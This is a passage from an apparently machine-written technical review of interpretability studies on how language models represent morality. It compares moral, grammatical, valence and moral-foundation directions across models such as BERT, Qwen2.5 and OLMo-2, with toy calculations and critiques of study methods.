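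The correlation of 0.75 shows that changing the morality of a sentence also moves its hidden state along the grammatical direction. It is not the cosine between the moral and grammatical directions, which can be perpendicular even when positions along them are correlated. For example, suppose that the moral direction is (1, 0) and the grammatical direction is (0, 1), and that good conduct gives the hidden state (2, 2) and bad conduct gives (−2, −2). The positions are then perfectly correlated, although the cosine between the directions is 0.

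The economic results fit a common axis less well. In Qwen2.5 7B, the correlation between positions on the moral and economic directions was 0.37 at layer 9 but −0.80 at layer 17. The correlation was also negative in the middle layers of Gemma 2 9B and Mistral Small 24B. So good deeds moved the hidden state towards "expensive" at some layers and towards "cheap" at others.

Closed models don't expose their hidden states, but some of their makers sell access to embedding models. Cho and colleagues used one of these, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, to build a moral vector by subtracting the embeddings of phrases like "morally wrong" from those of phrases like "morally virtuous". They built a grammatical vector the same way from phrases such as "well written" and "poorly written". The two vectors had a correlation of 0.58, while a control vector for physical movement had a correlation of only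 0.04 with each. By the formula for the first principal component, a single axis would capture (1 + 0.58)/2, or 79%, of two directions with a cosine of 0.58.

When Cho and colleagues projected the test sentences onto the grammatical vector, the positions had a correlation of 0.68 with human ratings of morality and only 0.14 with human ratings of grammar, so the vector mostly measured morality. But the phrases that define the moral and grammatical vectors express praise or blame, and the phrases for movement don't. The economic vector came from words like "expensive" and "cheap", which don't clearly praise or condemn anything, and Cho and colleagues found no conflation between it and morality in this embedding model. So the 0.58 could reflect approval and disapproval in general.

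### Reversing the morality direction

Cho and colleagues also intervened on the morality direction while models were rating sentences. At one layer at a time, they replaced every hidden state h with

h′ = h − α(d · h)d

where d is the direction, scaled to length 1. With α = 1, this deletes the part of the hidden state that lies along d. They used α = 2, which reverses that part instead, because deletion did not have reliable effects. For example, if d is (1, 0), the hidden state (3, 1) becomes (−3, 1).

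In the middle layers of Qwen2.5 7B, the intervention reduced the correlation between the model's moral ratings and human ratings from 0.92 to 0.68. Grammar ratings agreed more closely with human ones, and the correlation between economic ratings and price rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55. Ratings of unrelated properties, such as the size of animals, did not change consistently. The results were similar in Gemma 2 9B and Mistral Small 24B. This is good evidence that moral information along this direction interferes with grammar and economic judgments, rather than merely accompanying them.

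The same experiment indicates that the model's moral verdicts depend on more than one direction. If later layers took the verdict only from d, reversing d should have changed the correlation with people's ratings from 0.92 to about −0.92. Instead, the model's ratings still agreed fairly well with people's.

The conflation appears even in models that have not been trained to follow instructions. Cho and colleagues found that moral and grammatical positions were correlated in both the base and the instruction-tuned versions of three models. They suspect that the conflation comes from ordinary language, in which "good" can describe deeds, sentences and meals. Instruction tuning can still change the correlation considerably. The two versions of Qwen2.5 7B were statistically indistinguishable in the layers that mattered most, but at one layer of Mistral Small 24B, the correlations in the two versions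 differed by 1.07, so one must have been positive and the other negative.

### Moral or merely pleasant?

Most of the wrongs in these studies are also unpleasant to read about, so a model that represented only how upsetting a sentence is would still give selling fake cancer medicine a low score. Psychologists call the pleasant–unpleasant dimension of emotion "valence". BERT's moral direction looks like valence at its positive end, since smiling and complimenting are nice rather than virtuous. Greeting someone scored 0.8, while helping old people scored only 0.1, although the online participants rated both at 0.8 or higher.

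Language models have valence directions. Radwan (2026), in *Nine Emotion Centroids*, computed one without moral labels. He collected about 50 short passages for each of nine categories, including anger, joy, tenderness and a neutral baseline, and averaged the hidden states within each category. The first principal component of the nine averages was the valence direction. In Llama-3-8B, it ranked a random positive film-review sentence above a random negative one 77% of the time, compared with 83% for a probe trained on thousands of labelled sentences.

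Radwan then deleted this direction from the hidden states of three models. This lowered the accuracy of a sentiment classifier that read those hidden states by 5.5 to 37.2 percentage points, while deleting random directions lowered it by less than one point. However, the classifier had been trained on intact hidden states. *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (2026) trained a new probe after the deletion, which scored 0.907 on the same kind of ranking measure, compared with 0.909 before. Most of the information about sentiment was therefore also available along other directions.

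Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found a similar structure in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They computed vectors for 171 emotions from stories about characters who felt them. The first principal component explained 26% of the variance and correlated at 0.81 with human ratings of how pleasant the emotions are. That share almost matches that of BERT's moral direction, although nobody chose the stories for their moral content.

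These emotion vectors also affect choices that involve morality. Sofroniew and colleagues had the model choose between pairs of activities, ranging from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity made the model more likely to prefer that activity, and adding the "hostile" vector made it less likely to. The experiment measured preferences rather than judgments of right and wrong, but the two would be hard to separate here because the harmful activities were among the least preferred.

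*Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) provides more direct evidence from seven models. In its stories, the narrator expressed emotions unrelated to the act being judged. These emotions systematically shifted the models' moral judgments but not those of human annotators. Pleasant emotions mostly made acts more acceptable to the models, and unpleasant ones made them less acceptable. The exceptions were remorse, which is unpleasant but made acts more acceptable, and relief, which is pleasant but made them less acceptable. If the models' moral judgments reflected only valence, these two emotions should have had the opposite effects.

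Valence itself may not be a single axis. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) reports components in two open models that track human valence ratings, with peak correlations between 0.72 and 0.83, but their direction changed with the layer and the set of stories used. *Negative Before Positive* (2026) reports that negative valence depends on early layers and positive valence on middle and late ones. Researchers comparing a moral direction with a valence direction should therefore compute both at the same layer and try several sets of text.

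### How to separate the two

What these studies lack is a set of sentences in which morality and pleasantness vary independently, as morality and grammar do in the work of Cho and colleagues. Suppose that a model's hidden state has one number for pleasantness and another for moral standing:

| Sentence | Hidden state |
|---|---|
| Tom bandaged the injured dog. | (3, 2) |
| Tom kicked the injured dog. | (−3, −2) |
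| Ana wept as she confessed to a theft. | (−3, 2) |
| Ana enjoyed a lavish dinner with stolen money. | (3, −2) |

Subtracting bad from good in Tom's sentences alone gives (6, 4), which has a cosine of 0.83 with the pleasantness axis. This direction would score Ana's dinner 10 and her confession −10, ranking the bad act above the good one. Subtracting bad from good in Ana's sentences gives (−6, 4), and averaging the two differences gives (0, 4), a moral direction with no pleasantness component. If a model represented only pleasantness, the average would be (0, 0).

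A cosine of 0.83 is therefore compatible with a separate moral dimension. A better test is to compute a direction from mixed cases like these and check whether it still ranks new examples of good conduct above bad.

A second control uses pleasant and unpleasant text with no moral content. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) describes a valence vector that would be a suitable starting point, built from passages about states such as contentment, serenity, weariness and dread. Researchers could remove this vector from a moral direction and check whether the remainder still predicts moral ratings. They could also steer a model with the vector and check whether its moral ratings change as much as its pleasantness ratings. Adding sentences about misfortune would be enough to apply this control to Cho and colleagues' experiment. If "I broke my leg on holiday" also got a low rating for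 grammar, then the model would be conflating bad grammar with unpleasantness rather than immorality.

This gap also affects work on separate foundations. Reblitz-Richardson says the main control missing from the six-probe study is a matched emotional one. Some directions that appear moral may be even more general than valence, since *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) describes one that changes factual verdicts as well as moral ones.

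Even if valence accounts for much of the axis, the axis would still be relevant to morality, because feeling plays a part in moral judgment in both Haidt's theory and Schein and Gray's. But a model with only a valence axis could not distinguish immoral acts from merely disgusting ones, such as a diner spitting in his own soup.

### What a score leaves out

Even if we isolated a moral axis perfectly, we could not tell from it whether a model distinguishes one moral concern from another. Projecting a sentence's embedding onto a direction keeps one number and discards everything perpendicular to that direction. In BERT, stealing, eating meat and having a gun to hunt animals all scored about −0.6. These acts raise different concerns, and the rest of the embedding could easily represent the differences.

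Schramowski and colleagues report that the other leading components did not correlate well with human judgments of right and wrong. A direction that separated fairness from care would also fail to correlate with those judgments, because both have good and bad examples, so this result does not rule out further moral dimensions. Cho and colleagues' stimuli are no more informative on this point. The researchers labelled their 17 actions by how moral they were, not by foundation, and most of the published examples behind their morality direction involve saving or endangering lives.

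The evidence for a common good–bad axis is fairly strong, at least in BERT and in the open models whose internals Cho and colleagues examined. But a model could have this axis and also separate directions for different moral foundations, as in the toy model of cheating and cruelty. Looking for those directions requires text labelled by moral concern.

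## Six separately trained probes and what their directions share

Reblitz-Richardson collected sentences about six moral foundations, the original five plus liberty, and trained a separate linear probe for each without using sentences about the other foundations. Any resemblance among the six probes' directions should therefore come from the sentences themselves or from how the model represents them.

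### Models, sentences and probes

The main model was OLMo-2 1B, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 16 layers. Reblitz-Richardson repeated the analysis on OLMo-2 7B, which has 32 layers, and on OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of OLMoE contains 64 small networks, called experts, and sends each token through only eight of them. All three are base models from the Allen Institute for AI and had not been trained to follow instructions or refuse harmful requests.

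There were 40 moral sentences for each foundation, and each had its own matched neutral text. Claude Sonnet 4.6 generated a pool of 1,200 pairs from hand-written examples. Automatic filters then rejected neutral sentences that contained moral keywords, and a language model judged whether the rest were really neutral. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Output Dilution*, a companion paper about OLMoE, gives three pairs from the pool as examples. In paraphrase, they are:

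| Foundation | Subject of the moral sentence | Subject of the neutral match |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Taking in a person caught in a storm | Telling a lost visitor the way |
| Fairness | Promoting the best-qualified candidate, whatever the personal ties | Promoting whoever applied first |
| Loyalty | Exposing an employer's illegal dumping for the community's sake | Giving the board the company's quarterly earnings |

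Each foundation had 32 training pairs and eight test pairs. Reblitz-Richardson averaged the hidden states of all tokens in each sentence and trained one probe per foundation at every layer, which gives 96 directions for a 16-layer model.

The study distinguishes three possible outcomes. In "collapse", the six directions nearly coincide, with cosines above 0.95, and the model only detects that a text involves morality. In "isolation", they are perpendicular, and the model has six unrelated concepts. In "integration", they differ but overlap, in a pattern that matches what psychologists know about the foundations. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the models show integration. But almost any mean cosine between 0 and 0.8 would count as integration, so the label adds little information beyond the mean cosine itself. The results also meet only part of the definition, because the directions showed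 no sign of grouping into individualizing and binding foundations.

### Probes that are nearly always right

Every probe reached 100% accuracy on its test sentences at one or more layers of OLMo-2 1B. The lowest score at any layer was 87.5%, for care at the second layer. But each test had only 16 sentences, so 87.5% means two mistakes, and even a perfect score is compatible with a true accuracy of 79%.

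A classifier can also do well on this dataset without a language model. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) tested a classifier on the same kind of sentences using only which words occur in them, and it was right 86% of the time. In one pair, "She betrayed the woman" becomes "She greeted the woman", so the word "betrayed" is enough to tell the two sentences apart. The probes on hidden states already did well at the first layer, where a hidden state still mostly reflects individual words.

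One way to check whether the six foundation probes detect more than loaded vocabulary is to remove every pair containing a word such as "betray" from the training data, then test the probe on those pairs. Reblitz-Richardson describes this check but did not run it, arguing that a harder dataset made it unnecessary. But the harder dataset contrasts good conduct with bad and has no foundation labels, so testing on it can't answer this question for the six probes.

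### How much the directions have in common

The angles between the probes' directions matter more here than the probes' accuracy. In OLMo-2 1B, the mean cosine between the foundations' directions was lowest at the first layer (0.216) and highest at the seventh (0.274). In the last ten layers, where the directions were most stable, it ranged from 0.232 to 0.274. All 15 pairs of foundations had positive cosines at every layer.

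The cosines between the six directions vary little from layer to layer. If the directions overlapped only after the model had combined words into a moral interpretation, the cosines should have been much lower at the first layer, so a large part of the overlap may come from features of single words.

The table compares this overlap with the overlap among Reblitz-Richardson's six unrelated non-moral concepts, such as tense and sentiment, at one middle layer. The moral figure is 0.24 here, rather than the 0.26 measured directly, because it is averaged over resampled training sets, and resampling adds noise.

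| Six concepts | Comparison text | Mean cosine | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral foundations | A neutral match for each sentence | 0.24 | 0.22–0.25 |
| Non-moral concepts | A neutral match for each sentence | 0.013 | 0.005–0.020 |
| Non-moral concepts | The same 40 neutral statements for all | 0.53 | 0.51–0.55 |

The six non-moral probes were as accurate as the moral ones, so their low cosines are not due to a failure to find the concepts. This control shows that probes trained on matched pairs do not always have similar directions. It also makes noise an unlikely explanation of the moral result, since both sets of probes had the same number of training pairs. With a shared set of neutral sentences, the directions for the unrelated concepts were even more similar to each other than those for the moral foundations.

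### A closer comparison

We would expect tense and sentiment to have little in common, whereas care and loyalty are both moral topics. A closer control would use six subtopics of one non-moral subject, such as tennis, football, rowing, boxing, cycling and chess. For example, "She served an ace" could be paired with the neutral sentence "She served the soup". The six directions would probably overlap because each probe would separate sentences about competition from sentences about everyday life.

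If the mean cosine for sport were also about 0.25, the moral result would show only that the model represents morality as a subject, as it does sport, whereas a sport mean of 0.05 would suggest that the moral foundations are unusually closely related. Reblitz-Richardson finds that the shared component is about 20 times as large as in the non-moral set, but the concepts in that set are unrelated to one another, unlike the moral ones.

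How the neutral sentences were chosen could also contribute. In every moral pair, the same kind of filter and judge removed moral content from the neutral side. If the remaining sentences tend to be bland and businesslike, like the one about quarterly earnings, all six directions point away from blandness. Matching each sentence separately does not prevent this, because the matches may still share a style.

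The neutral sentences are also not always neutral. Giving directions to a lost stranger is a small kindness, and promoting whoever applied first follows a rule that some people would consider fair. Reblitz-Richardson reports that moral content in the neutral sentences raises the cosines, and treats the range of 0.22–0.27 as a lower bound because the filters removed most of that content. This seems backwards, since any moral content that remains would make the measured values too high. Noise in the estimated directions is a better reason to think that the true cosine is higher.

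Emotion may also be what the directions share, since sentences about betrayal or rescue are more stirring than sentences about earnings. Sentiment was among the six non-moral concepts, but a single emotional concept can't show what several would share. Reblitz-Richardson did not run a matched emotional control, which would need several emotional but non-moral contrasts, for example about illness, storms, reunions and winning a race, each with its own calm match.

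### Is the shared component a good–bad axis?

The probes on this dataset separated moral text from neutral text. They did not have to distinguish kind acts from cruel ones, although Reblitz-Richardson describes them as recovering "moral valence". Whether goodness or badness contributes to the shared component depends on how many of the moral sentences describe violations.

Reblitz-Richardson does not report that number. Of the four example pairs in the two companion papers, only the one about betrayal has a violation on its moral side. The other three describe sheltering someone, promoting on merit and reporting illegal dumping. Four examples are too few to estimate the proportion, but they show that the dataset contains both violations and good conduct.

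The proportion makes a large difference. Take again the toy model with three numbers for goodness, fairness and care, where kicking the dog is (−2, 0, 3) and bandaging it is (2, 0, 3). If three quarters of the care sentences describe violations, their average goodness is −1, so the difference of means for care is (−1, 0, 3). The table shows what happens to the cosine between care and fairness if both have the same proportion of violations:

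| Violations among the moral sentences | Direction for care | Cosine with fairness |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | (−2, 0, 3) | 0.31 |
| 75% | (−1, 0, 3) | 0.10 |
| 50% | (0, 0, 3) | 0 |
| 25% | (1, 0, 3) | 0.10 |
| 0% | (2, 0, 3) | 0.31 |

The model has the same good–bad axis in every row, but the axis contributes nothing to the cosine when good and bad examples are equally common. In the middle rows, its contribution would be even smaller with trained probes, because goodness would vary widely within the moral class, so the probes would give it little weight.

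Unequal proportions of good and bad conduct would have a more visible effect. If all the care sentences described kindness and all the fairness sentences described cheating, the cosine would be −0.31. Reblitz-Richardson's cosines were all positive, so goodness could be the main source of the overlap only if all six foundations leaned the same way, either towards violations or towards good conduct. A topic or an emotional charge shared by good and bad conduct would produce positive cosines whatever the mix, which makes "this text is about morality" or "this text is emotionally charged" a more natural interpretation than "this is bad". Labelling the 240 moral sentences, which are public, and computing the directions separately for good and bad conduct would test this.

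The harder dataset gives better evidence of a good–bad direction in OLMo-2 1B. Reblitz-Richardson wrote 200 pairs of sentences that keep the main action the same and change its moral character through the context. In one pair, someone lies to her parents, either to protect her brother or to humiliate him. The pairs fall into four types, which change the motive, the recipient, the consequence or the roles. A probe trained on three types and tested on the fourth was right 85% of the time on average, compared with 60% for a classifier that used only the words.

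Pleasant words alone are unlikely to explain this. Accuracy was at least 80% on every type of pair, including those in which the recipient changes. In those pairs, the better deed can have the sadder wording, as when someone gives a last loaf of bread to a "hungry" rather than a "wealthy" stranger. However, giving bread to a wealthy stranger is pointless rather than wrong, so some pairs contrast a good deed with a morally neutral one.

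The same model therefore has two candidates for a general moral direction. One is the component the six foundation probes share, and the other is the direction that separates good conduct from bad. Measuring the cosine between them would be a simple test of whether they are the same.

### How the overlap develops during training

The Allen Institute for AI publishes copies of OLMo-2 1B saved during pretraining. Reblitz-Richardson trained the six probes on 37 of these copies, spaced 1,000 steps apart, and averaged the cosines over the last ten layers.

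| Training step | Mean cosine between foundations | Mean accuracy of the probes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 0.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| 2,000 | 0.31 | 0.87 |
| 5,000 | 0.34 | 0.97 |
| 36,000 | 0.29 | 0.96–0.98 |

The decline continues to 0.26 in the fully trained model. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that the model first learns what the foundations have in common and then slowly differentiates them.

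The early rise is too large to be an accident, but the decline is less certain. A previous version of this experiment did not fix the probes' random starting weights, and the mean cosine jumped between about 0.28 and 0.38 for reasons unrelated to the model. Fixing the starting weights removed the jumps. But if chance in training the probes can move the result by 0.1, we would need to see a decline of 0.05 with several different sets of starting weights before relying on it.

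Even the value of 0.06 before training is a little surprising, because the mean cosine between six random directions in 2,048 dimensions would usually be within about 0.01 of zero. An untrained model still gives each word its own vector, so words that recur across the foundations could produce a small overlap. If all six probes began from the same fixed weights, any trace of those weights that survived the probes' training could also contribute, since all six directions would share it.

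The timing also gives a reason to distinguish the shared component from a good–bad axis. At step 2,000, the mean cosine was already 0.31, close to its peak. At that step, a probe tested on an unfamiliar type of pair in the harder dataset was right only 67% of the time, and its accuracy didn't reach 82% until about step 9,000. So most of the overlap between the foundations' directions appeared before the model could reliably distinguish good from bad conduct by context, although it may already have had a cruder good–bad distinction based on loaded words.

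### Other methods and models

Directions computed as differences of means overlap more between foundations than probe directions do, with a mean cosine of 0.41 rather than 0.22 at the first layer of OLMo-2 1B. For the same foundation, the two methods' directions have a cosine of 0.67–0.72, so about half of the squared length of a probe's direction lies along the difference of means. Reblitz-Richardson interprets this to mean that probes find more of what is specific to each foundation, while differences of means find more of what all the foundations share.

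Reblitz-Richardson also subtracted each neutral sentence's hidden state from that of its moral match and took the first principal component of the 32 differences. This component explained only 8–11% of their variance and classified sentences poorly. Reblitz-Richardson attributes this to the small number of pairs. A simpler explanation may be that principal component analysis usually begins by subtracting the average, which would remove the average difference between moral and neutral sentences, the direction that the difference of means uses.

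The probe results were similar in the other two models. The mean cosine ranged from 0.193 to 0.244 across the layers of OLMo-2 7B and from 0.219 to 0.287 across those of OLMoE. Noise may have lowered the cosines in OLMo-2 7B, where only 110 of 192 directions passed the study's stability threshold, so its slightly lower values do not show that a larger model separates the foundations better.

OLMoE is made of separate experts, but it does not confine moral content to a few of them. Reblitz-Richardson trained a moral–neutral probe on the output of each of the model's 1,024 experts, and 1,020 of the probes were more than 75% accurate. The model was also hardly more likely to send moral text than neutral text to any particular expert.

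Adding random noise also revealed no reliable differences in robustness between the foundations within either model. Reblitz-Richardson added increasing amounts of noise to the hidden states until each probe's accuracy fell below 60%. Every probe fell below that threshold with less noise in OLMoE than in OLMo-2 1B, mostly because OLMoE's hidden states contain smaller numbers.

All three models come from one laboratory and were trained on similar text. Their agreement shows that the result does not depend on model size or on a mixture-of-experts architecture, but the cosines between the probe directions might differ in a model trained on very different text.

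### The same foundations in other sentences

The Moral Foundations Vignettes are short scenarios that Scott Clifford and colleagues published in 2015. People sorted them by foundation, so the labels do not depend on one researcher or on a language model. Reblitz-Richardson took the five vignettes per foundation that people had classified most consistently and computed differences of means in OLMo-2 7B, using the same neutral sentences for every foundation.

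The mean cosine was between 0.42 and 0.62, depending on the layer. At the layer where it was 0.62, the same method gave 0.41 for the original dataset. Reblitz-Richardson attributes the higher figure to the small number of vignettes and relies only on both figures being positive. But a shared baseline makes cosines positive even for unrelated concepts, and a small sample would normally lower them. The higher figure more likely reflects features that the 30 vignettes share and the neutral sentences lack, such as their format or the fact that they describe wrongdoing.

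Comparing the two datasets with each other is more revealing. For each foundation, Reblitz-Richardson measured the cosine between the direction from the vignettes and the direction from the original sentences:

| Foundation | Cosine between the two datasets |
|---|---|
| Liberty | 0.21 |
| Sanctity | 0.20 |
| Care | 0.19 |
| Loyalty | 0.17 |
| Fairness | 0.14 |
| Authority | 0.07 |

All six cosines are higher than expected by chance, since random directions in this model's 4,096 dimensions typically have cosines within 0.03 of zero. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the directions reflect the model's representations rather than a peculiarity of one dataset. But the cosines are still very low. The two directions for care have a cosine of 0.19, while directions for different foundations within the original dataset have a mean cosine of 0.41. On this measure, a direction for care resembles a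 direction for loyalty from the same dataset more than it resembles a direction for care from the other dataset.

The alignments also do not show that the foundation labels carry over between datasets. If the probes trained on both datasets picked up only a common moral component, and nothing specific to care or loyalty, every foundation would still align positively with every other. Testing the labels would require checking whether care in the vignettes is closer to care in the original sentences than to loyalty, fairness and the other foundations, but the study reports alignments only for matching foundations.

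We can use the same numbers to estimate how similar the shared component is in the two datasets. If a set of directions has a mean cosine of c, each direction has a part of length √c along the set's common axis. If the two datasets had the same common axis, the shared parts alone would give a cosine of √0.41 × √0.42, or about 0.41, using 0.41 for the original sentences and the lowest value, 0.42, for the vignettes. The measured alignments average only 0.16, so the two common axes must have a cosine of 0.4 or less unless the foundation-specific parts point in opposite directions. This estimate is rough because the figures come from different layers, but it suggests that much of what the six foundations share in one dataset differs from what they share in the other.

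The original set of directions generalises better within its own dataset's style. Reblitz-Richardson applied them to short narratives about moral conflicts, each paired with a neutral narrative. For every foundation, the moral narrative scored higher than the neutral one in more than 95% of pairs, although the thresholds learned from the original sentences no longer worked. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote both the original sentences and these narratives, so some of the generalisation could come from its writing habits.

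The low agreement between datasets also makes the differences between foundations harder to interpret. The cosine between the care and loyalty probes is 0.26, but two care probes trained on different sentences might differ nearly as much. Reblitz-Richardson's stability test does not settle this, because each resampled training set contained, on average, only about 20 different pairs, all from the original probe's training set. The pool of 1,200 pairs includes 160 unused ones for each foundation, enough to train five more care probes on new sentences. If their cosines with each other were about 0.8, then 0.26 would be good evidence that the foundations are distinct, but if they were about 0.3, most of the apparent difference between care and loyalty would come from the choice of sentences.

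### Why clustering does not find the foundations

Reblitz-Richardson also tried to find the foundations without using their labels. Two clustering algorithms sorted OLMo-2 7B's hidden states for the moral sentences into two to eight groups, with the number chosen to make the groups as distinct as possible. Adjusted mutual information measured how well the groups matched the foundations, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for the match expected by chance.

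The best score at any layer was 0.032. Using a small number of clusters cannot explain such a low score, because two clusters that each contained three complete foundations would score about 0.55. The clusters were also poorly separated, so the moral sentences did not form clear groups of any kind.

This is compatible with accurate probes, because clustering and probing respond to different things. Suppose that a hidden state has one number for the setting of a sentence and another for its moral concern:

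| Sentence about | Hidden state |
|---|---|
| Fairness at work | (10, 1) |
| Care at work | (10, −1) |
| Fairness at home | (−10, 1) |
| Care at home | (−10, −1) |

An algorithm that looks for two clusters will separate the work sentences from the home sentences, because those are far apart, and its clusters will contain no information about the moral concern. A probe with weights (0, 1) gives the setting zero weight and separates fairness from care perfectly. Similarly, BERT's embeddings of ordinary verbs had a good–bad direction, but it did not account for most of the variation.

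Reblitz-Richardson proposes that the clustering algorithms found the shared moral component instead of the foundations. This is unlikely, because only moral sentences were clustered, and a component present to the same degree in every sentence cannot divide them into groups. The algorithms more plausibly grouped the sentences by topic, setting or sentence structure.

The contradiction is also smaller than the near-perfect accuracies suggest. The care probe learned to distinguish sentences about care from neutral ones, and the loyalty probe did the same for loyalty, but neither had to distinguish care from loyalty. All six probes could have passed their tests by detecting loaded language, without representing any difference between the foundations. A classifier trained to sort the moral sentences into the six foundations would test that difference directly, especially if it were tested on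 the vignettes rather than on sentences from its training dataset.

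## Whether harm and fairness come apart, and which foundations lie close together

The two psychological accounts disagree most sharply about fairness. In Moral Foundations Theory, cheating violates fairness, which is a separate concern from harm, whereas Schein and Gray would say that cheating seems wrong because someone seems to suffer from it. If language models represented unfairness as a kind of harm, we would expect their directions for care and fairness to be unusually close.

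### Care and fairness in OLMo-2 1B

Reblitz-Richardson published the cosines between all six foundation probes at three of the model's 16 layers:

| Pair | First layer | Eighth layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalty–authority | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Liberty–authority | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| Liberty–loyalty | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Authority–sanctity | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Fairness–loyalty | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
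| Fairness–authority | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Care–fairness | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Liberty–sanctity | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Care–loyalty | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Loyalty–sanctity | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Fairness–liberty | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Care–sanctity | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Care–liberty | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Fairness–sanctity | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Care–authority | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
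| Average | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

At the eighth layer, care and fairness have a cosine of 0.26, the average for all pairs. Fairness is slightly closer to loyalty and authority, at 0.29 each.

A gap of 0.03 is too small to rely on. When Reblitz-Richardson resampled the training pairs, the confidence interval for the average of all 15 cosines extended about 0.015 either side. A single cosine is less certain than the average, and its interval could be up to √15 times as wide, or about 0.06 either side. Fairness is closer to loyalty and authority than to care at all three layers, but the layers don't confirm this independently because their probes learned from the same sentences. New sentences could also change the cosines much more than resampling does.

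The care direction has the lowest average cosine with the other five directions at all three layers. At the eighth layer, it averages 0.23, compared with 0.29 for loyalty and for authority. Noise is an unlikely explanation, since the care direction was about as stable as the others at that layer. The result is the opposite of what the harm account suggests. If every kind of wrongdoing involves perceived harm, then harm could be what the six directions share, and the care direction should have the highest average, because text about care is the most plainly concerned with harm.

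This is evidence against care being the hub of the model's moral directions, but weaker evidence against dyadic morality. The care sentences describe kindness as well as cruelty, so the probe may detect text about people's welfare rather than about an agent hurting a victim. A better test would use sentences in which harm and unfairness vary independently. For example, copying answers on an ungraded practice quiz is unfair but hurts nobody, while a referee's correct decision may be fair and still upset a player.

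### Care and fairness in 14 other models

Yu and colleagues measured how far apart the foundations are instead of the angles between their directions. For each pair of foundations, they computed a difference of means from short vignettes and projected Reddit posts onto it to give each post a score. Human annotators had labelled each post with a single foundation. The distance between two foundations is the average amount, in standard deviations, that one foundation's scores would have to move to match the other's. For each pair, they report the largest distance among the layers where the two sets of posts come out in the expected order.

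If the scores of both sets follow bell curves of equal width, a distance of 0.82 means that a random post from the higher-scoring set scores higher than a random post from the other 72% of the time. At a distance of 0.07, it does so 52% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

Fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 of the 14 models. The models form seven pairs, each with a base and an instruction-tuned version, and both exceptions are versions of Qwen2.5 32B. If each pair were a coin toss, fairness would be closer to authority in at least six of the seven pairs about 6% of the time. Treating all 14 models as separate tosses gives a probability below 1%, but the two versions in a pair are not independent. Even the 6% figure overstates the evidence, because three of the pairs are different sizes of Qwen2.5 and all 14 results come from the same vignettes and posts.

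Yu and colleagues also computed a fairness direction by comparing fairness vignettes with breaches of social norms, and it was unreliable in three of the four Llama models. In at least some layers, posts about fairness scored lower on it than posts about social norms. This could partly explain a short distance between the fairness and authority directions.

Still, the same ordering appears in OLMo-2 1B with different text and a different method. Together, the two studies are moderate evidence that fairness is not especially close to care. It is less certain whether fairness is closer to authority. If it is, one possible reason is that people often write about both in connection with employers, courts and schools.

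### Opposites within a foundation

Models also represent good and bad conduct differently for care than for fairness. Li, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*, studied 23 open models using 16,135 everyday actions from Social-Chemistry-101. Crowd workers had assigned each action to a foundation and judged how good or bad it was. Li, Teng and colleagues subtracted the average hidden state across all actions from each action's hidden state, then averaged the results for the clearest examples of each category, such as care, harm, fairness and cheating. The cosine between a foundation's good and bad averages varied greatly by foundation.

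We can interpret these cosines using the toy model of cheating and cruelty. Suppose that good and bad conduct share a component of length c, which represents the concern at stake, and lie a distance g on either side of it along a perpendicular good–bad axis. Their cosine is then

cos = (c² − g²) / (c² + g²)

It is positive if the shared concern is the larger component and negative if the difference between good and bad is larger. Solving for c²/g² gives the last column of the table.

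| Foundation | Average cosine between good and bad | Models with a positive cosine | Implied c²/g² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 0.65 | 21 of 23 | 4.7 |
| Care | 0.31 | 18 of 23 | 1.9 |
| Fairness | −0.29 | 4 of 23 | 0.55 |
| Loyalty | −0.56 | 2 of 23 | 0.28 |
| Sanctity | −0.75 | 0 of 23 | 0.14 |

So the representations of kindness and cruelty are mostly similar, presumably because both concern someone's welfare, while those of fair and unfair conduct are more different than similar. A model can separate virtue from vice even when the cosine between their representations is positive, though Li and colleagues take a positive cosine to mean that it fails to. In the toy model, honesty and cheating have the hidden states (2, 3) and (−2, 3), whose cosine is 0.38, and a probe with weights (1, 0) separates them perfectly.

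This is some evidence that models treat harm and fairness differently, although results varied a lot between models (the standard deviations were 0.38 for care and 0.43 for fairness). It does not show that harm and fairness have separate good–bad axes, because the cosines depend on the relative lengths of c and g, not on whether those axes line up.

Linear probes also recovered the crowd workers' labels poorly. The best probe for all ten categories explained 26% of the variance, and the best result for a single foundation was 34%, for care. The foundation probes in OLMo-2 1B were nearly perfect on matched sentence pairs, but that task was easier. The labels for everyday actions are also noisy, because each came from a single annotator.

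### More than one kind of fairness

Models may represent fairness as more than one concept, just as Atari and colleagues found that people treat equality and proportionality as largely separate concerns. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) instead distinguishes formal equality, which means treating everyone alike, from difference-aware fairness, which takes relevant differences between groups into account. In the models it examined, the representations of formal equality used 11% fewer neurons on average and spanned 14% fewer effective directions than those of difference-aware fairness.

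The distance between fairness and care could therefore depend on which kind of fairness the sentences describe. One of Reblitz-Richardson's fairness sentences is about promoting the best-qualified candidate, which is a matter of proportionality. Sentences about sharing food equally among hungry children might give a direction much closer to care.

### Probes for ethical categories

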